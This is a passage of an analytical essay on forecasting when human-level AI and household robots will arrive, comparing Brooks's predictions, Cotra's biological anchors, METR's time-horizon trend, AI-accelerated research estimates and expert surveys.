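In 1987 McCarthy doubted that household servant robots would arrive by 2037. Brooks (2026) is also doubtful. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote in July 2026 that nobody had shown a robot, even in a laboratory, that could get around a typical cluttered home with steps. He said the homes in companies' videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. They succeeded by doing a single job on the floor, where a mistake usually means a missed patch of carpet.

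Robots made notable progress in November 2026. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

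A success rate of 96% sounds nearly finished. Suppose, though, that a household job such as clearing the table has ten steps, that the robot completes each one 96% of the time, and that a failure at any step spoils the job. Its chance of finishing is

0.96^10 ≈ 0.66

so it fails about one time in three. To finish 99% of the time, it would need a success rate per step of

0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.999

The robot already seems to work, but its failure rate would have to fall fortyfold, from one step in 25 to one in 1,000.

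The calculation underestimates the robot's chances if it can notice a failure and try again. A single retry, also with a 96% chance of success, raises the success rate for each step to 99.84% and the chance of finishing the job to 98.4%. A robot can pick up a sock it has dropped, but retrying doesn't help if it has broken a glass or injured somebody. Engineers can therefore gain a great deal by teaching robots to recognise their mistakes, but mainly in jobs where mistakes do little harm.

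Factories have an advantage over homes because a worker can stand by to correct a robot's mistakes. A robot that packs one part every 30 seconds and fails 4% of the time needs help about five times an hour. One worker could look after several such robots, and whether that saves money depends on wages and the price of the robots. A family that bought a robot to avoid housework would have to correct its mistakes themselves. Brooks noted in January 2026 that the companies planning to put humanoid robots in customers' homes all intended to have people operate them remotely.

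He also cited the head of a humanoid robot company who expected the machines to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would mean about 13 million robots in four years. McCarthy's doubt is harder to judge. The November results make a capable prototype before 2037 look more likely than it did a year earlier, but neither robot was working in a home. For ordinary use, a robot must also be safe around children and affordable for families. Brooks expects an affordable robot that can get around a home no earlier than 2035. If one arrived that year and could also do the housework, McCarthy would be wrong by two years.

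### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks promised in 2018 to review his predictions every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. The table compares some of them with the situation in 2026.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Nearly true of Waymo in San Francisco since 2024, with remote helpers |
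| A robot that gets around almost any US home | 2026 (laboratory), 2035 (affordable) | No laboratory demonstration by July |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 (laboratory), 2028 (in use) | No plausible demonstration by July |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | 2023 (laboratory), 2025 (in use) | Chatbots in wide use, though Brooks thinks their memory inadequate |

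Brooks thinks he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. But he predicted that things would not happen before a given date, such as 2028, and a prediction like that is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, so it holds even if the thing never happens. His record is therefore good evidence that the executives promised too much, but weaker evidence that he can tell when a technology will arrive.

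He was clearly too pessimistic about taxis in San Francisco. Waymo now offers a service that, by his own account, looks and feels like the one he did not expect before 2032. He does not quite count this as a mistake, because Waymo's cars rely on human helpers and sometimes drop him some way from his house. This is a fair objection, since the companies had promised cars that needed no help. But most people would still call the service a driverless taxi, because nobody is at the wheel and it takes passengers close to home.

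He has since underestimated Waymo again. In July 2026 he expected it to go from five cities to ten by the end of the year, and thought it could not possibly reach 50 in 2027, because that would require fivefold growth. By October it was in 15, so reaching 50 would take a little more than threefold growth. That is still unlikely in one year, and his date looks safe, but by a smaller margin than he thought. He also admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times after eight years and 582 times after sixteen. Even large, expensive machines can spread quickly once they work reliably and have a customer, which for Falcon 9 was often SpaceX itself.

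Adoption can also be slow when the technology is ready. By 1996 engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. Brooks says his usual rules of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic. There was no technical obstacle, but network operators found it easier to keep patching the old system than to replace it.

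### Why chatbots spread so fast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users.

This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of hype, of deployment and of economic change. In his view, even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely. His example is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft did not adopt until 2012. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, and that generative AI might need ten years where the car had needed fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different"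 mistake. ChatGPT's adoption is evidence for the reader's view if the measure is how many people use a technology.

Chatbots avoided most of the obstacles that delayed driverless cars. People already had the phones and computers they needed and could start for free. No regulator had to approve chatbots city by city. Most importantly, a person usually reads the answer before acting on it, so a chatbot can be useful even if it is wrong one time in ten, a failure rate that would rule out a driverless taxi. Brooks anticipated part of this in 2018, when he expected conversational agents to go quickly from the laboratory to wide use because millions of homes already had devices that could run them, such as the Amazon Echo.

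The interval is longer if measured from the first impressive demonstration. In mid-2020, OpenAI showed GPT-3, which could already write fluent paragraphs on request. A hundred million people were using a chatbot two and a half years later, after OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions and given them a simple chat window. That is still very fast compared with the 33 years between Dickmanns's van and Waymo's first driverless rides for the general public, in Phoenix in 2020.

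Using a chatbot now and then is also much easier than reorganising work around one. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in 2024 that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but only about one worker in ten used it every working day. An employee trying a chatbot can ignore its mistakes, but an employer who wants it to approve insurance claims with nobody checking has to find out how often it will be wrong, decide who will handle unusual cases, and settle who is liable for its mistakes.

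## Present arguments about when human-level AI will arrive

Hardly anyone in the current dispute about human-level AI denies that it is possible. People disagree about the timing, F(t), and estimate it in very different ways.

### The brain with a price attached

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on "biological anchors" that estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that could change the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the estimate on the human brain, the usual proof that intelligence is possible. She assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a machine would need about ten times as many to match it. She was much less sure how much computing the training would take, so she made six guesses and gave each a weight.

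| Anchor | Training takes as much computing as | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if it gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network needs if feedback takes weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
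| Evolution | All our ancestors' nervous systems performed | 10% |

She kept back the last 10% in case none of these was right.

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and the price of computing would halve every two and a half. The largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached about 1% of the richest country's GDP. Her median estimate was about 2050, moving to 2040 under more aggressive assumptions and 2080 under more conservative ones.

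A simplified version shows where such a date comes from. Suppose training takes 10^35 operations with the algorithms of 2020, a dollar bought 10^17 operations that year, and both the computing required and its price halve every two and a half years. After t years the cost in dollars is

(10^35 / 10^17) × 2^(−t/2.5) × 2^(−t/2.5) = 10^18 × 2^(−0.8t)

A project with $100 billion could afford this in 2049. If training takes 10^41 operations, roughly Cotra's figure for evolution, the project could not afford it until 2074. If training takes 10^24 operations, roughly her figure for a human lifetime, it would have cost only $10 million in 2020. Knowing that brains exist doesn't help us choose between these figures.

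Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method in 2021. He pointed out that Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and had expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the number one uses is a poor guide to the number the other needs. His objection applies to the step where Cotra turns a price into a date, because someone who can afford the computing must also know what to do with it. Armstrong and Sotala had found this gap in earlier forecasts based on hardware.

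Cotra's date also depended heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI later estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Using that rate, the simplified calculation gives 2032 instead of 2049. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the economy.

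Most of the evidence in the biological anchors method is about when human-level AI will arrive, so the method doesn't rely on inferring that it is reasonably easy to build from the fact that it is possible. But the method can only estimate when one known obstacle, the cost of computing, will go away.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are largely software work, and times them. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is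 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long they take the model, which usually finishes several times faster. A model's chance of success at tasks as long as its horizon varies from task to task, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

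METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or every 131 days counting only models from 2023 onwards. To turn this trend into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to decide how long a task such an AI could do. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours in February 2026, and treats a year as 2,000 working hours.

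| Task a human-level machine could do | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month's work | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year's work | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Forty years' work | Late 2030 | Late 2032 |

The choice of task has a limited effect on the forecast date because the time horizon grows exponentially. Choosing forty years of work instead of one month's, a task 480 times as long, delays the date by only three to five years. Errors in the times recorded for humans matter little for the same reason. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that systematic errors in these times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the faster rate, that would shift a date by about five months. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

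It matters far more whether the exponential trend continues and whether it measures the right thing. Every row of the table is beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR considered measurements unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that even that model's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by the time she wrote this, had predicted in January that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this much too low.

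In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters should give more weight to recent doublings than to those between 2 and 30 minutes.

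METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work and results that are hard to score. Models also do worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length.

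In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its tests, and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

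*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

METR's trend is the kind of evidence that is missing when a forecaster infers "reasonably easy" from "possible", and it is good evidence about software tasks whose results a computer can check. A forecaster who applies the same date to all intellectual work needs another reason to think that progress on those tasks carries over to the rest. Similar trends in other fields are one such reason, but they don't show how far the slowest field lags behind software.

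### From automated coders to a date

The AI Futures Project built a model around METR's time-horizon trend to predict when AI will speed up its own development. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026 the project had become dissatisfied with using time horizons to predict when this milestone will arrive. Its forecasters did not know how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

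They added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes

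log2(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives about May 2028. His lowest plausible figure for the current uplift was 1.04, based on a METR study. Starting there, the same calculation gives early 2030. Staff surveys at Anthropic pointed the other way, with reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They said they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing, but admitted they might have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

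The forecasters also adjusted the model's results for obstacles it might have left out. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for shortages of training data and unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. McCarthy's caution is a reason to adjust for unknown obstacles, though nobody can calculate by how much.

The project's record is mixed. In August it judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. Three months later, new evidence suggested that AI was helping to build AI more than the project had expected.

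### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, better AI will speed up that research, and progress could accelerate without more people. I. J. Good made this argument in his forecasts, but he had no measurements of how fast the process would go. In 2026 METR tried to measure it by examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

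The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence again came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that evidence could help other AI developers.

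Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the missing evidence. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing for training. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Using somewhat different assumptions, Cotra put the figure at two to three times.

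Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computers to run experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, in the sense that

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computers, researchers need four times as much labour to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. Cotra raised the second figure to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

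Critics doubt that the acceleration can sustain itself. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argued that faster researchers still have to wait for computers, electricity and clean data to test their ideas. Cotra's formula includes computing but sets no upper limit, so a hundred times the labour still makes discovery ten times as fast.

A stricter limit would fit the same numbers. Suppose that researchers' work used to take up two thirds of a project's time and waiting for experiments the other third, and that AI cannot shorten the wait. With labour 12 times as fast, the project as a whole goes

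1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/12) ≈ 2.6

times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of two to three. But it can never go more than three times as fast, however good the AI becomes. On Cotra's formula Anthropic could be at the start of a long acceleration, while on the stricter one it has already had most of it. AI might also shorten the wait by choosing better experiments, so the truth could lie between the two.

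METR (2025) ran a small pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters when there was still little to measure about the effects of automating AI research. It noted significant disagreement about whether this automation would transform the economy.

The AI Futures Project reacted strongly to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If nobody deliberately slowed development, they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

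One of their methods kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is risky, because a figure so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. They looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several also relied on Anthropic's recent pace or its staff's reports. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4, much of the case for 2027 no longer holds.

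This argument goes well beyond inferring ease from possibility, since it contains a measured rate, an explicit mechanism and a prediction that can soon be tested. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from one year at one company to continued acceleration, and from tasks that a computer can check to the judgement that research also needs. Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring that judgement. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

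### No barrier in sight

METR also reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a reason to think that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, might be less than a year away, though he allowed that a bottleneck might still appear.

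McCarthy would answer that nobody can list the ideas they don't yet know they need. Physicists could not properly study the instabilities that made Zeta fail until they built it, and developers of driverless cars solved ordinary driving before they learned how much trouble the rare cases would cause.

A careful search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often such a search would find an obstacle if there were one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that something will sharply slow AI research in the next year, and that an investigation like METR's would detect it in advance half the time. When the investigation finds nothing, the chance of a slowdown falls to

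(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43%

That is a real improvement, but a substantial chance of an obstacle remains. If the investigators would have detected only one in ten such obstacles, the chance of one would fall only from 60% to 57%. Because the finding covers only the next year, it is also much weaker evidence about 2035 than about 2027.

The "no visible barrier" argument comes closest, among current arguments for early dates, to inferring "reasonably easy" from "possible". Someone who uses it alone treats a lack of known objections as evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. The argument is much stronger alongside a measured trend, because it then supports the claim that the trend will continue. Forecasters also imagine barriers that turn out not to exist, as Todd did when he expected research mathematics to need insights that AI lacked.

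### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, then people start using the products, and finally industries reorganise around them.

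Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with one large motor. They gained a lot only when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same caution to the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that many Americans used generative AI, but for only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

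They also think slow adoption limits what AI can learn. Much of the knowledge a job requires is unwritten, so developers can get it only by using AI in that job. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to begin with small trials. The decades between Dickmanns's van and Waymo fit this well.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for delay rather than assuming it, but their reasons mainly concern deployment. AI could match people at most intellectual work in 2028 and still take until 2050 to change most workplaces. They don't give a date for human-level AI because they doubt that crossing any single threshold would have sudden effects.

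AI research also fits their argument poorly. A company that uses its own model to improve its next one needs no outside customers and no change in the law, and can reorganise its own work in weeks. If METR's estimate is right, at least one company has gone through several of their stages quickly. Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative of METR's newer tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

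### Ten conditions and 0.4%

The most precise argument for a late date is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It was written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both thought AGI was possible and likely to come eventually, and Sanders worked at OpenAI, which was trying to build it. The paper lists ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

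| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
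| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%.

Multiplying ten probabilities tends to give a low result even when each one looks generous. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Small errors in the same direction also multiply. If each of the ten estimates should have been a quarter higher, the product would be nine times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They wrote that it could go wrong by ignoring alternative routes or by using probabilities that don't take the earlier successes into account, but thought they had avoided both errors.

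The second error is hard to avoid. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, each of three technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Each step looks like an even bet, so a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 three times and gets 12.5%. The true chance is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

because success at the first step is good evidence that the problem is easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did raise some of their estimates for this reason, such as those for building chip factories, but it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough before estimating the tenth.

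Their lowest figure, 16%, again depends on how much computation the brain performs, which they took to be 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. In the simplified version of her calculation, a factor of 100,000 delays the date by 21 years. The same existence proof therefore supports an early date or a late one, depending on which events in the brain someone counts as operations.

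Much of the remaining pessimism comes from the target, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. An AI that could do any intellectual task for $1,000 an hour would not count. Dropping the conditions on cost and robots raises the probability from 0.4% to about 4%, and keeping only the two conditions on algorithms and learning raises it to 24%. The 0.4% is therefore mostly a forecast of deployment and a poor guide to when human-level AI will first exist. The individual estimates are still useful because a critic can say which one is wrong.

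### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts that a large panel made in April and May. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

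Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this would happen, they then estimated when. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition. Someone who held the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance would reach 50% in about 2057. The panel estimated the probability of the condition separately from the date given that condition, which makes its answers much easier to interpret than a single date. But surveys have shown that the wording of such questions can move the answers by decades.

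The panel was also cautious about nearer events. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would have an 80% chance of completing METR tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel answered before the Millennium Prize proofs and METR's study of Anthropic, so it might well give earlier dates now. Its medians show what informed people believed in the spring, but not which of them had good reasons for their dates.

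### What superintelligence would invent

Claims about the world after human-level AI are backed by much less evidence about timing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that AI will "likely" develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two of automating research. Molecular nanotechnology would build objects by placing individual molecules. Other writers also predict Dyson spheres, vast collections of solar panels around a star.

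Epoch AI divides the claim into two parts: that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, and that enough brilliant AI workers could then build almost anything in a few years. It considers the first part quite plausible. As for the second, few people have tried to work out how hard any of the technologies this would involve are to develop, and this is where writers most often treat physical possibility as a time estimate. For example, they conclude that a superintelligence would soon build a Dyson sphere because no known law of physics forbids one and a superintelligence is by definition very capable.

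Epoch AI proposes estimating how hard it would be to develop specific technologies, one at a time. A researcher would precisely define a technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself. They would then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need.

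One objection is that people have already done the work Epoch AI wants. Epoch AI replies that most of them have studied economic growth, which is a poor guide to when a particular invention will arrive. Others point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. The only public example Epoch AI could find was by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for robots to build and found that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, one gigawatt would become about 4,000 in 48 weeks, more than the world's average electricity use today. The calculation starts with a working first gigawatt and plenty of robots, so it leaves out the time needed to build them.

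Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this to be useful. Epoch AI responds with examples of successful foresight. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point. They also support only half of its proposal, because Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something could be done and how, but their calculations didn't predict when it would happen. The other half, estimating how long AI workers would take, is harder, and these examples give no reason to think that people are good at it.

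The last objection is that people cannot predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as top human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If they could not, forecasters would still learn what held them up. Suppose they had to build ten generations of tools, each needed to make the next, and each took six months to build and test. That would take five years however many AIs worked on it. A superintelligence could finish sooner only by skipping generations or building them faster.
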